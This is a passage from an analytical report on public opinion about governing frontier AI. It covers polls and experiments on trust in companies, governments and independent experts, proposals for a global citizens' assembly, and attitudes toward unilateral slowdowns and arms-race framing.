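|---|---|---|
| The September 2026 accord | The company | The company's own board |
| The EU's AI Act | The European Commission | The Commission, which can restrict or recall a model |
| An agency like the Food and Drug Administration | The government | The agency |
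| A scientific academy | Its members | Nobody has to |

In the first three, the experts get their power from a company, an international authority or a national government. Only the academy is independent of all three, and it can't stop a release. So people seem to want whichever of the three is in control to involve independent experts, more than they want the experts to be in control themselves. Gallup's respondents favored both expert testing and government regulation, and many of Verasight's wanted both outside evaluators and a government with the final say.

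Only a third of Navigator's respondents chose a new federal agency, though it would surely employ experts, so for many of them being outside the government was apparently part of the appeal of independent experts. But even experts outside the government need a law that requires companies to give them access to their models and abide by their findings. State legislators have been considering one version of this, a framework for independent verification of AI products, according to Fathom's *Americans Want Trust, Accountability, and Independent Expertise as AI Guardrails*. Central banks are a familiar compromise, in which a legislature creates the bank and politicians appoint its governors, who then set interest rates without needing political approval. The appointments still matter, since a president who can fill every seat with allies can influence the bank's decisions without giving orders.

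### A global citizens' assembly

In September 2026, Amodei and Altman promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access to their systems that employees have. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, argue that this is useful but insufficient, because evaluators who are engaged by the companies and apply the companies' own risk thresholds cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. They propose a global citizens' assembly, independent of both the developers and national governments.

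A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, usually chosen by lottery to resemble the population, who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Experts testify but don't vote. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) had already argued for using one to govern AI. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, described a global assembly that organizers were then setting up, with climate as its first subject.

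The September argument rests on game theory. Landemore and Tang compare the AI race to a "stag hunt", in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but each can catch a hare alone. Each hunter would prefer the stag but gives up on it if they expect the others to leave.

Suppose two countries each value a shared slowdown at 4, racing at 3 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone at 0. If a country thinks its rival will also slow down with probability p, slowing down is worth 4p to it on average, so it should slow down only if p is above 3/4. A believable report that the rival is keeping its promise raises p, so both can slow down without a world government to force them. Landemore and Tang say this requires verification and a witness that every side finds credible.

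The conclusion depends on a shared slowdown being worth more than a lead. Suppose racing while the rival slows down is worth 5 instead of 3. Racing is then better whether the rival slows down (5 against 4) or races (3 against 0). This is a prisoner's dilemma, and even a perfectly credible witness wouldn't change the decision. Landemore and Tang reject this model because a lead in unsafe AI might ruin the leader too. A government that thinks disaster unlikely could reasonably disagree, and would then need a penalty or a treaty to make it slow down.

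In an essay the month before, Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, set out how a global assembly might come about in three stages:

1. AI companies use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and who should govern it, and AI models turn the answers into a draft set of principles within months.
2. People discuss the draft with each other online, with AI systems as facilitators.
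3. Local and national assemblies, ideally combined with referendums, feed into a global assembly that can ratify, amend or replace the draft.

The United Nations would convene the last stage. Parts of this process have precedents. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project worked with about 1,000 Americans to draw up principles for a model, and in 2022 Meta brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries for online discussions. But companies are free to ignore the consultations they run, and Landemore notes that a small internal team, with a few outside experts, wrote the principles Anthropic published in January 2026.

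Landemore concedes several objections. Chatbot users don't represent humanity, and an investigation by The Economist found that AI models' values are often more extreme than those of the average person in the 88 countries it used for comparison. A process that starts on the companies' platforms also begins under the control of an interested party, which is a problem for a proposal about independence. The result wouldn't be binding either. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce and many signatories violate, but which still makes violations more damaging to the countries that commit them. Countries that refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or to chips.

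The small size of assemblies is another difficulty. Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that they have historically had tens or hundreds of members, although it expects AI tools to let far more people contribute. Even a perfectly representative assembly would have political problems. If 1,000 members mirrored the world's population, about 40 would be American and 170 Chinese. It seems very unlikely that Congress would let such a body decide how fast companies in California develop AI, or that the Chinese government would let the Chinese members speak freely.

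Assemblies are also slow, while a decision about a dangerous model may have to be made within hours. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that officials could make the decision within emergency limits an assembly had set in advance, and another assembly could review afterwards whether they had acted legitimately.

It isn't clear that the public wants a direct role in AI decisions. Fathom found that 43% of Americans consider community input in these decisions very important, compared with 90% for child safety. The figure for community input was one of the lowest among the 20 principles it tested. Americans who pick independent experts in a poll are asking for people who know more than they do, which an assembly of ordinary citizens would not provide.

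## Whether trust in an institution leads people to want it in control

Independent experts may do so well in American polls because people want control to go to whichever institution they trust. If so, a government that wants public support for controlling frontier AI has to earn the public's trust first.

But people may also want an institution in control without trusting it. Suppose a voter rates her trust in AI companies at 2 out of 10, in an international body at 3 and in the federal government at 4. She doesn't really trust any of them, but she wants the government in charge because she distrusts it least. If scandals took two points off every score, she would still choose the government, because her choice depends only on the gaps between the scores. Another voter may know nothing about international inspectors and want them only because she is afraid of what her own government would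 do unwatched.

The evidence fits these two voters better than it fits the simple account. But nearly all of it is correlational, and correlations can't show whether trust changes anyone's mind about who should decide.

### Trusting companies more but preferring the government

In June 2018, YouGov surveyed 2,000 US adults for *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020). Each respondent rated their confidence in five institutions, drawn at random from a list of 15, to manage AI in the public's best interests, and did the same for developing AI. Confidence in tech companies to manage AI was 41%, compared with 26% for the federal government, and no institution reached a majority. Respondents had the most confidence in university researchers (50%) and the US military (49%) to develop AI.

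A later paper, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), gives average scores from the same survey, on a scale from 0 (no confidence at all) to 3 (a great deal):

| Institution | Average trust |
|---|---|
| US military | 1.56 |
| Partnership on AI | 1.35 |
| Tech companies in general | 1.33 |
| Microsoft | 1.26 |
| Amazon | 1.22 |
| Google | 1.20 |
| Apple | 1.19 |
| NATO | 1.17 |
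| US intelligence agencies | 1.16 |
| International organizations | 1.10 |
| United Nations | 1.06 |
| US government | 1.05 |
| Facebook | 0.78 |

Only the military scored above the midpoint of 1.5. The US government and the United Nations were level. The scores aren't perfectly comparable, because those for companies appear to combine the questions about developing and managing AI, while the others come from one question each. But the gap of 0.28 between tech companies and the US government is more than five times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

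If people wanted control to go to whoever they trusted most, Americans in 2018 should have preferred companies to the government and had no preference between the government and an international body. In an experiment seven years later, Lundgren and Tallberg found that Americans were indeed indifferent between national and international rules, but preferred rules written by governments to rules written by firms.

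Trust in some companies has fallen in between, but most later surveys that asked about both still found at least as much trust in companies as in the government. The Fathom and Pew surveys described earlier both found this. Yet voters preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by more than two to one.

People can trust a company to make good products without wanting it to write its own rules. Their trust can also vary widely by task, as Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) shows. The consultancy polled 1,566 registered voters with the polling firm co/efficient in May 2026. In that poll, 54% named Google as the company they trusted most for online search, but only 10% named it as the one they trusted most to develop AI responsibly. Google still ranked first among eight companies on responsible AI development, because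 59% chose none of them or were unsure. A high trust score for "tech companies" may therefore mostly reflect satisfaction with search engines and phones.

Questions about the people in charge can be just as vague. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), asked in November about the heads of major AI companies, doesn't mention any decision those leaders might make. Someone who calls them untrustworthy could be thinking of safety testing, layoffs or how they treat their users.

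Trust in the government depends less on the task, and many people want it to act even though they don't trust it. In the poll by Veleonis, 58% of voters favored more federal regulation of AI, while 83% distrusted Congress to regulate it responsibly. So at least 41% of voters (58 + 83 − 100) wanted more federal regulation but distrusted Congress to do it responsibly. Some of them may be counting on a federal agency to write the detailed rules.

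### When distrust decides

Comparing Democrats with Republicans gives a cleaner test, because the two parties differ widely in how much they trust the current government. In Pew's March 2025 survey, Republicans were 18 points more likely than Democrats to trust the United States to regulate AI effectively. But in Verasight's June 2026 survey, the two parties were almost equally likely to want the government to have the final say in safety disputes. If trust determined who people want in control, Republicans should have been more likely to want this.

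The two surveys were more than a year apart, but Democrats were still the more doubtful party in the CBS News survey of May 2026. Presumably many Democrats distrust the Trump administration but distrust AI companies more. Others may have thought of the government as an institution that will outlast its current leaders.

In March, more voters sided with Anthropic than with the Pentagon in their dispute over the company's limits on military use. Two months later, Veleonis found that negative views outnumbered positive ones by at least 20 points for Anthropic and by 33 points for Amodei. The samples were different, and opinion of the company may have worsened in between, but trust in Anthropic probably doesn't explain why a plurality backed it. More likely, many of these voters trusted the Pentagon even less or agreed with the limits.

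People who distrust one institution may not agree on which other institution should replace it. Financial Express' *70% young Americans distrust AI’s biggest names* reports a CNBC/Generation Lab survey of 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34, in which majorities distrusted every technology leader listed to act responsibly on AI, from 65% for Satya Nadella of Microsoft to 81% for Alex Karp of Palantir. (Among adults of all ages, 74% have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.) Asked who should set the rules, the young respondents split almost evenly between the federal government (40%) and an independent expert body (36%), while only 8% wanted no regulation.

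### Trust in the seven-country experiment

Lundgren and Tallberg provide the most direct evidence, because the same people reported their trust and chose between decision-makers. Respondents rated their confidence in their national government, the United Nations and technology companies on seven-point scales. For each institution, Lundgren and Tallberg then split respondents at the median confidence rating and compared the choices of the more and less trusting halves.

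| Respondents with more trust in | How their choices differed |
|---|---|
| Their national government | They preferred governments over firms more strongly |
| The United Nations | They preferred international rules slightly more strongly |
| Technology companies | They preferred governments over firms less strongly, but still slightly preferred governments |

All three differences are in the direction we would expect if people wanted the institutions they trust to have control, so trust has some connection with the choice. But the people with the most confidence in technology companies did not, on average, want companies to write the rules. They may have trusted governments too, or thought that even a good company shouldn't regulate itself.

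Support for international rules depended more on a general willingness to cooperate with other countries than on confidence in the UN. Respondents who had said before the experiment that their country shouldn't give up sovereignty to solve global problems showed essentially no preference for international rules. So a person who thinks poorly of the UN may still want an international agreement on AI, provided they accept giving up some sovereignty. This makes sense because the experiment's definition of international rules didn't mention the UN.

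The comparison may overstate the difference between the two attitudes. Lundgren and Tallberg left out everyone who chose the midpoint on the sovereignty question and compared people on either side of it. But they split the whole sample at the median for trust in the UN, which put many people with nearly identical views into opposite halves. Dropping the people in the middle would probably have widened the gap for the UN as well. The sovereignty question is also very close to what it's supposed to predict, because preferring international rules for AI largely means accepting some loss of sovereignty to solve a global problem.

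The result about sovereignty deserves more weight than the three comparisons by trust for two more reasons. First, Lundgren and Tallberg registered the sovereignty prediction in advance, while the trust comparisons were exploratory, and researchers who try many comparisons will find some differences by chance. Second, the trust questions came after the experiment, so people who had repeatedly picked government proposals might well have reported more confidence in government than they would have beforehand.

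Differences between countries could also explain part of the result for trust in government. Chinese participants preferred governments to firms far more strongly than participants from any other country in the experiment, and Chinese respondents to international surveys usually report high confidence in their government. If many of the Chinese participants were in the more trusting half, that half would prefer governments more strongly even if trust made no difference within any country.

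Trust was even more weakly related to whether people wanted AI regulated at all. People with high trust in government scored 0.12 points higher on a seven-point scale of support for regulation than those with low trust, after controlling for age, education, income, country and other attitudes. The difference for trust in technology firms was 0.13 points. Lundgren and Tallberg treat neither difference as statistically significant. People who saw AI as a risk scored 0.63 points higher than those who saw it as an opportunity.

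### Why the gap between two kinds of trust matters

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why trust in government has such weak effects by itself. It uses answers from 1,099 US adults surveyed between May and July 2023 to test whether trust predicts support for slowing AI development and for banning certain advanced AI, such as systems smarter than humans.

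The table shows how much support changed, in standard deviations, when an attitude rose by one standard deviation. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers differ. The figure in parentheses is not statistically significant.

| Attitude | Slowing AI, trust only | Banning AI, trust only | Slowing AI, with risk added | Banning AI, with risk added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | +0.23 | +0.20 | +0.16 | +0.12 |
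| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.11 | −0.14 | (+0.05) |
| Trust in AI systems | −0.37 | −0.39 | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk of AI | n/a | n/a | +0.49 | +0.59 |

All these figures also hold age, sex, income, education, politics and exposure to AI constant. Once perceived risk is included, a one-step rise in trust in government goes with about a quarter of a point more support for slowing AI on a 1-to-7 scale (0.16 × 1.56, the standard deviation of support). The same rise in perceived risk goes with about three-quarters of a point more. People seem to want AI restricted mainly because they think it's dangerous, much less because they trust the government to restrict it.

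In the first column, the figures for trust in government (+0.23) and trust in companies (−0.27) are nearly equal and opposite. If a person's trust in the government alone rises by one standard deviation, predicted support for slowing AI rises by 0.23. If their trust in companies also rises by one standard deviation, the two effects nearly cancel, for a total change of −0.04. So the prediction depends on how much more someone trusts the government than the companies, as it did for the first voter at the start of this section. The two figures are less evenly matched for bans, where trust in companies matters less.

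In real life the two usually do rise together. People who trusted governments in this survey also tended to trust AI companies, with a correlation of 0.68 between the direct question about trust in governments and the measure of trust in companies. (A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.) As a result, trust in government alone tells you almost nothing about whether a person wants AI slowed down. The arithmetic works out neatly. The broader measure of trust in government, which the table uses, has a correlation of 0.50 with trust in companies and 0.39 with trust in AI systems, so its overall correlation with support for slowing AI should be about:

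0.23 − (0.50 × 0.27) − (0.39 × 0.37) ≈ −0.05

The correlation between trust in government and support for restrictions in the data is also −0.05. People who trust government more are more supportive of restrictions only when compared with people who have the same level of trust in companies and the same level of trust in AI.

This agrees with older research on regulation in general. Zhang and Dafoe describe one study in which people with less trust in others wanted more government regulation, even where they thought the government was corrupt. A follow-up with more data found that people prefer government regulation if they trust the government more than they trust major companies.

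However, Bullock and colleagues measured trust in government in 2023 by averaging three questions, and only one asked about trust directly. The other two asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI. A person can think a government is able to shut down a data center without trusting it to do so wisely. On the direct question, people who trusted governments more were less likely to support slowing AI, with a correlation of −0.28. Some of the positive association in the table may therefore come from people who think regulation would work, whether or not they trust the government.

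The study also measured whether people wanted AI restricted, which is a separate question from who should restrict it. On the second question, David, Choung and Seberger (2024), in *Who is responsible?*, asked 525 US adults in an online survey how much responsibility for governing AI belongs to the government, to corporations and to individual citizens. Belief in the government's responsibility was related to ethical concerns about AI. Belief in corporations' responsibility was related to both ethical concerns and trust in AI. People who gave responsibility to individuals tended to stress fairness and the human side of trust in AI.

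So people seem to have turned to the government because they were worried, while confidence in the technology had more to do with whether they turned to companies. That fits the 2023 results well. But "responsibility" is as ambiguous here as in the Fox News poll, and the trust was in AI, not in the institutions.

### How distrust can make AI more welcome

Trust in institutions can also affect how people feel about AI itself. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) suggests two pathways. In the stewardship pathway, people who trust their institutions may welcome AI because they expect those institutions to manage it responsibly. In the substitution pathway, people who distrust their institutions may welcome AI because they hope it will replace officials or experts they consider corrupt, biased or incompetent.

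Low trust in an institution can make people more or less favorable to AI, depending on whether they think it will replace the institution or serve it. If a town council gives building permits to the mayor's friends, a resident may be delighted to hear that an AI system will process the applications, because she expects it to treat everyone equally. Others who distrust the council may oppose the system because they expect the council to rig it. In a neighboring town where people trust the council, residents may welcome the same system because they expect the council to supervise it properly.

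Flanders and Nungsari analyzed provisional data from the World Values Survey, covering 40,960 people in 24 countries. Of those who gave a view, 57% thought AI was good for humanity. Believing that science and technology make the world better was by far the best predictor of a favorable view. Trust in other people and confidence in social media were also associated with favorable views, but when people had more confidence in government than their compatriots had, this could be associated with unfavorable ones.

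The researchers also sorted respondents into 11 groups by their values and social position, without using their opinions of AI. The group most favorable to AI, at 62%, consisted of secular people with liberal views on private life and relatively weak confidence in institutions. A group of well-connected people who join civic organizations and trust institutions was 56% favorable. This difference between the groups looks like substitution. But within the first group, people with more confidence in institutions were more favorable to AI, which looks like stewardship. Both patterns can be true because the groups also differ in other ways. Differences between the groups account for only 0.7% of the variation in people's views of AI.

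The survey had no question about whether people want AI to replace any particular institution, so it can't show that either pathway exists. For the substitution pathway, Flanders and Nungsari rely on an earlier study of content moderation, in which distrust of humans was associated with greater trust in machines as moderators. That link seems plausible for removing abusive posts, but deciding whether a frontier model is safe enough to release is a different kind of job, and people who distrust officials may not want AI to do it.

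The same reasoning applies to choices between human institutions. People who trust their government may accept an international body that it helps to run, while people who distrust it may want the international body to replace it. Greeks, for example, trusted the EU to regulate AI much more than they trusted their own country to do so. Lundgren and Tallberg offer a similar explanation for why people in Brazil and South Africa were relatively open to letting companies write the rules. They cite research showing that publics favor alternatives to the state where it is less able to govern complex technology.

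A weak overall correlation between trust in government and support for international control could be the result of two strong effects that cancel out. For example, if half of a country's people want international control because they trust their own government, and the other half want it because they don't, a survey would show no relationship between trust and support.

### Trust as a cause or a consequence

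Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that people want an institution in control because they trust it, since their policy views may shape whom they trust. Someone who wants AI development to continue at full speed might tell a pollster that AI companies are trustworthy because the companies share that goal. If the companies all began supporting a pause, that person might quickly stop trusting them.

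Party loyalty can produce the same pattern. Many Americans take cues from their party on both whom to trust and what to support. If Republican politicians praise an agency and call for it to have more power, Republican voters may come to trust the agency and want it to have more power, and the two views will correlate even if neither caused the other. A general liking for an institution can have the same effect. Pew found that people who viewed a foreign power favorably were far more likely to trust it on AI.

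Class and education may also matter. In another exploratory comparison from the seven-country experiment, people with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs preferred governments to firms by 8.6 percentage points more than people with none of these. If such people also have more confidence in government, some of the apparent effect of trust could be an effect of their social position.

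Or trust may reflect a person's attitude to institutions in general. Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* reports a social media post in which Amodei attributed the industry's unpopularity to a decades-old distrust of companies, governments and the tech industry. He wrote that AI is "just the latest iteration of it". The high correlation between trust in governments and trust in companies in 2023 supports this explanation. These questions apparently measure, in part, how trusting a person is, which does little to predict which institution they would put in charge.

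But he is at most partly right, because people do tell institutions apart. In 2018 more than four in ten Americans had no confidence at all in Facebook, and it scored far below every other company. The survey took place soon after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy misused Facebook users' data, but the scandal doesn't fully explain the result. Facebook was already well behind in a pilot survey that Zhang and Dafoe ran in July 2017, before the scandal broke.

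Experience with AI may also affect trust. TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* describes a British survey in which 59% had an unfavorable opinion of AI companies. Opinion differed little by party but greatly by use. Among people who had never used AI, 76% were unfavorable, compared with 34% of daily users, the only group with more favorable than unfavorable views. Using AI may make people like the companies, but people who dislike the companies may also refuse to use their products. If use builds trust, and trust affects whom people want in control, support for company control should grow as AI spreads.

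In Zhang and Dafoe's data, trust didn't even predict whether people supported developing AI. Each extra point of confidence in companies, the government or international bodies was associated with a difference in support of 0.03 points or less on a five-point scale, which is indistinguishable from zero. In research on genetically modified food and nanotechnology, by contrast, people who trusted the institutions that develop and regulate a technology were more likely to accept it. AI was less familiar to the public in 2018, and perhaps people's views of it did not yet depend on their views of any institution.

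Researchers could avoid most of these problems by changing people's trust in an experiment and then asking them who should decide. Suppose they tell a random half of their respondents that a regulator missed a serious flaw in an AI model. In this half, 30% trust the regulator, compared with 50% in the other half, and 41% want it to make release decisions, compared with 45%. Party and education can't explain these differences, because respondents were assigned at random. If the story changed preferences only by lowering trust, then about one in five of the people who lost trust (4 ÷ 20) also stopped wanting the regulator to decide.

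Experimenters who try to change only trust can easily change perceived danger by mistake, and perceived danger has large effects. People who read the story also learn that AI models can have serious flaws, which might make them want more regulation and so hide some of the effect of lower trust. A story about the regulator's director taking bribes from a construction firm would be better, since it doesn't involve AI. Bullock and colleagues mention an experiment in which telling people about jobs lost to automation raised support for AI regulation among those who knew more about technology.

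Flanders and Nungsari propose a different experiment. Respondents would read about AI systems that have identical abilities but differ in which institution uses them, who owns them, who benefits and how much humans oversee them. If people who distrust an institution liked a system that replaced it more than one that served it, that would be good evidence for the substitution pathway. Researchers could use the same design to describe a frontier model and vary who approves its release. This would show whether people with different levels of trust react differently to the same decision-maker, but not whether raising their trust would change their choice.

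## How people react when a company or country acts alone

No law required Anthropic to get anyone's agreement before choosing which organizations would receive its Mythos model first. A person could think a developer should make such a choice and still dislike the developer making it alone. Pollsters studying control ask people who should decide, but they rarely ask whether it matters that the decision-maker acted alone.

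Unilateral action is a decision one company or country makes without the agreement of others it affects. People might object to it for at least three reasons, which lead to quite different conclusions about frontier AI.

### Why people might object

One reason is that the people affected had no say, as when a Californian company's release puts hospitals in Kenya at risk.

Another concern is that the company or country may be acting in its own interest. Companies profit from releasing models, but they can also profit from holding one back, since scarcity makes a product look powerful.

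People may also object because rivals might not follow. A developer that stops for six months while its competitors carry on could lose customers and staff without making anyone safer.

The table shows how strongly someone with each concern should object to three kinds of unilateral action.

| Concern | A company restrains itself alone | A company proceeds alone | A country slows down alone |
|---|---|---|---|
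| Others had no say | Mildly, mostly on behalf of people denied access | Strongly | Mildly, since its own voters had a say and foreigners face less risk |
| It may be serving itself | Only if the restraint seems profitable | Strongly | Hardly at all, since slowing down is costly |
| Rivals may not follow | Strongly | Not at all | Very strongly |

Someone who worries only about rivals will not object to a company releasing an AI system on its own, and may even see the rivals as a reason to hurry. Someone who cares about consent will object to that release but mostly forgive a company that holds a system back on its own. A finding that people "dislike unilateral action" would therefore be nearly useless without their reasons. The remedy also depends on the reason, since consultation helps if people want a say, an outside check helps if they suspect self-interest, and only some assurance about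 competitors helps if they fear that rivals will carry on.

The best way to tell these concerns apart would be an experiment that describes the same frontier AI decision to every respondent and varies only whether the company or country acted alone. Nobody seems to have published one, so all the evidence below is indirect. The seven-country experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg comes closest, but its respondents could easily imagine every country adopting strict rules separately, so choosing national rules didn't mean choosing to act while others did nothing.

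### When rivals don't hold back

Polling on weapons shows the effect of worry about rivals most clearly. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project surveyed 3,128 US adults between April 25 and May 5, 2025, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). Of these adults, 39% supported US development of autonomous AI weapons and 48% opposed it. Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that when Gallup asked people to suppose that other countries developed such weapons first, 53% were in favor and 32% against. At least 14% of adults (53 − 39) therefore supported US development only in the scenario where other countries went first.

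The political scientist Michael Horowitz found much the same in earlier research. *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a Colgate Maroon-News article about one of his lectures, reports that Americans' moral objections to autonomous weapons largely disappeared when they learned that adversaries were already building them. They also became more supportive if the weapons would protect American troops.

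Weapons are an extreme case because their main purpose is to counter rivals who also have them. People may be less willing to match a rival's unsafe chatbot.

Surveys about slowing down AI in general suggest the same thing. Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would pause advanced AI development in the United States until a new federal regulator had set rules, and would permanently ban superintelligent systems. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68% supported the bill and 25% opposed it, and that 63% of Republicans supported it. Common Dreams describes a pause that doesn't depend on what China does, but voters may not have noticed that, or may have assumed that other countries would do something similar.

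Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports an April 2026 Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters that mentioned China. A majority preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead. A year earlier, a majority had given a similar answer when the stated downside was that American companies would become less competitive. Most voters in that earlier survey also wanted to keep the American lead and slow China's progress.

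These wishes are hard to satisfy together if the United States acts alone. The same difficulty appears in the September CBS News survey, in which Americans wanted AI development to slow down, but most also thought the country must develop AI faster than China. The United States can do both only if China also slows down or is already far behind. Many respondents seem to want the result of a joint slowdown, but pollsters did not ask them how to achieve one.

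Prominent campaigners for a pause don't ask for one country to stop alone. *Every Debate On Pausing AI* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known of them, who writes that the aim is not for any country to "unilaterally cease AI research and fall behind". David Krueger, who gave the keynote speech at recent protests, describes a sequence in which company leaders, then the United States and China, and then the rest of the world agree to stop if the others do. A poll that asks only whether people favor "a pause" counts supporters of this plan together with people who would stop regardless of what others did.

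### Messages about an arms race with China

An experiment from 2018 tested whether talk of a race changes what Americans want. It was part of the YouGov survey of 2,000 US adults in which Zhang and Dafoe measured trust in institutions. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes the design. Everyone read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China, with billions of dollars going into surveillance, autonomous weapons and cyber operations. A control group read nothing more. The others read one of three short news articles:

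- a nationalist article, which said the US should invest heavily to stay ahead of China and quoted a senior National Security Council official
- an article about the risks of an arms race, which said it could make a catastrophic war more likely and quoted Elon Musk
- an article about common humanity, which gave the same warning and quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people

Respondents then said how far they agreed with two statements. One was that the US should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the US should work hard to cooperate with China, for example through joint work between research labs and common safety standards, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

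| Article | Support for investing | Support for cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Nationalist | No clear change | No clear change |
| Risks of an arms race | Fell, by 27% in GovAI's estimate | No clear change |
| Common humanity | No clear change | No clear change |

The article about risks made people less keen to race but not detectably keener to cooperate. We would expect this if some readers became more afraid of the race but still doubted that China would be a reliable partner. In the same survey, Americans on average put the chance that the US and China could cooperate at 48% for aligning AI with human values and 40% for preventing abusive surveillance.

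The Hawking article surprisingly had no clear effect, even though it gave the same warning about war. Perhaps Musk was a more persuasive messenger in 2018, or the appeal to humanity distracted readers from the danger. The articles differed in both argument and speaker, so we can't tell from this experiment which explanation, if either, is right. Testing three articles on two statements also gave six chances to find an effect, so finding one is not strong evidence.

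The nationalist article may have added little because everyone had already read that an arms race was under way. Its failure doesn't show that talk of a race has no effect, because there was no comparison group that hadn't heard about the race.

Most respondents also didn't see cooperation and more military investment as opposites. Answers on the two were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), and 29% of those who wanted cooperation also wanted more military investment. Because a country can do both, respondents could support both without choosing between them, so the results are a poor measure of attitudes to unilateral action.

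### Nobody should control it alone

Two small randomized experiments, posted online by the person who ran them, asked Americans more directly about acting alone. In one, with 39 people, participants worked through questions about whom they would trust with sole control of superintelligent AI, and most concluded they would trust nobody. In the other, with 40 people, participants imagined being US president after an AI breakthrough and had to decide whether to launch a pre-emptive strike on China. Neither exercise significantly changed attitudes to international cooperation.

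Attitudes toward international cooperation on AI were already very favorable. On a seven-point scale, average agreement that no single country should have sole control of superintelligent AI was above 6 in both experiments. Average agreement that a joint international project would be better than a competitive race was between 5.6 and 6.1.

With so few people, an exercise could have worked and still looked like a failure. Suppose 20 people did the exercise, 20 did not, and answers within each group had a standard deviation of 1.2 points. The difference between the two averages would then have a standard error of

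1.2 × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 0.38 points

A difference must be about twice its standard error to be statistically significant, so here it would need to be nearly 0.8 points. If the exercise really raised agreement by half a point, an experiment of this size would detect that only about one time in four. Detecting it four times in five would take about 90 people in each group. An average above 6 on a scale that ends at 7 also leaves less than a point of room to rise.

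The high baseline may not be specific to AI, because people would probably oppose one country having sole control of almost anything, including the world's vaccines, satellites or wheat. A researcher would have to ask about those as well to find out whether AI is special. The statement about a joint project is harder to dismiss because it compares two arrangements, although "competitive race" makes one of them sound bad. Voters split almost evenly on the plainer choice between coordinating and acting independently in Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation*.

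In the crisis scenario, 90% of conservatives authorized the strike, compared with 20% of liberals, although the two groups' attitudes to cooperation were statistically indistinguishable. Even if only ten conservatives and ten liberals faced the decision, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time, but the gap's true size is very uncertain.

Attacking another country to stop its AI program is an extreme case of acting alone. Most of the conservatives apparently saw no conflict between such an attack and their support for cooperation, and there may not be one. If China is about to gain sole control of superintelligent AI, someone who believes no country should have that control could see a strike as a way to prevent it. Agreement with the principle is therefore weak evidence of whether people would let their own government act alone in an emergency.

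### Climate policy and the use of force

Researchers know far more about unilateral action on climate change than on AI. In climate policy, too, each country bears the burden of its own restraint while others share the benefit. A simple theory predicts that people will refuse to cut emissions unless other countries do too.

Surveys on climate change suggest that most people support acting even when others do less. *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (Tingley and Tomz, 2013) analyzes a 2009 survey of the United States and 12 European countries. On average, 79% of people wanted to do as much as possible against climate change even if others did less, and the American figure was 76%. The paper also uses a World Bank poll of 16 countries that asked what people's own country should do with and without an international agreement. In that poll, 73% of Americans said their country should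 act either way, 13% said it should act in neither case, 12% said it should act only if others did, and 3% said it should act only if others didn't. In China, 96% said their country should act either way.

These questions didn't mention any cost, and doing as much as possible sounds admirable. *Domestic provision of global public goods* (Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer, 2022) found in experiments in China and the United States that other countries' behavior affects public support for climate policy only in some situations.

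*Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* examines how one country's climate promise affects opinion abroad. In ten major emitting countries, people became more willing to support ambitious policy when another country pledged to act unconditionally, but not when it promised to act if others did. If the same held for AI, the conditional pause that Krueger describes would gain support at home more easily than an unconditional one but might do little to win over the Chinese public.

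What is true of acting alone on climate may well not hold for AI. A ton of carbon that Germany doesn't emit helps a little whatever China does, but if one AI developer stops and another builds the same dangerous model three months later, the restraint may have achieved only a three-month delay. It can even backfire if the developer that stopped was the more careful of the two. Climate policy also involves less military rivalry, since a country that burns less coal doesn't usually fear that its neighbor will use the extra coal against it.

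One part of the climate evidence seems easier to apply to AI. Tingley and Tomz found that people were reluctant to punish polluters by polluting more themselves, but many were willing to impose economic sanctions on them or shame them in international forums, especially if the polluter was breaking a treaty. An AI equivalent would be for a country to slow its own AI development while denying chips to a rival that doesn't. Americans might support that combination, since 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats in the AI Policy Institute's June survey supported export controls that keep AI software and hardware from adversaries.

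Research on war concerns countries that proceed rather than hold back. In *Let's Get a Second Opinion* (2011), the political scientist Joseph Grieco and colleagues found that Americans were more willing to support military intervention if an international body such as the UN Security Council had endorsed it. They argue that voters who doubt the president's judgment treat the endorsement as a second opinion. This fits suspicion of self-interest better than a wish for consent, because people are reassured that someone with different interests looked at the plan and agreed.

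A company that wanted to release a risky model might gain public support in the same way, by getting approval from an evaluator or a foreign regulator. But the Security Council is famous and has a recognized role in approving wars. No institution has a comparable role for frontier AI, and approval from an unfamiliar one may not reassure people much.

### A restricted release and a call to slow down

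Two events in 2026 gave pollsters a chance to ask about real decisions, and they mostly missed it.

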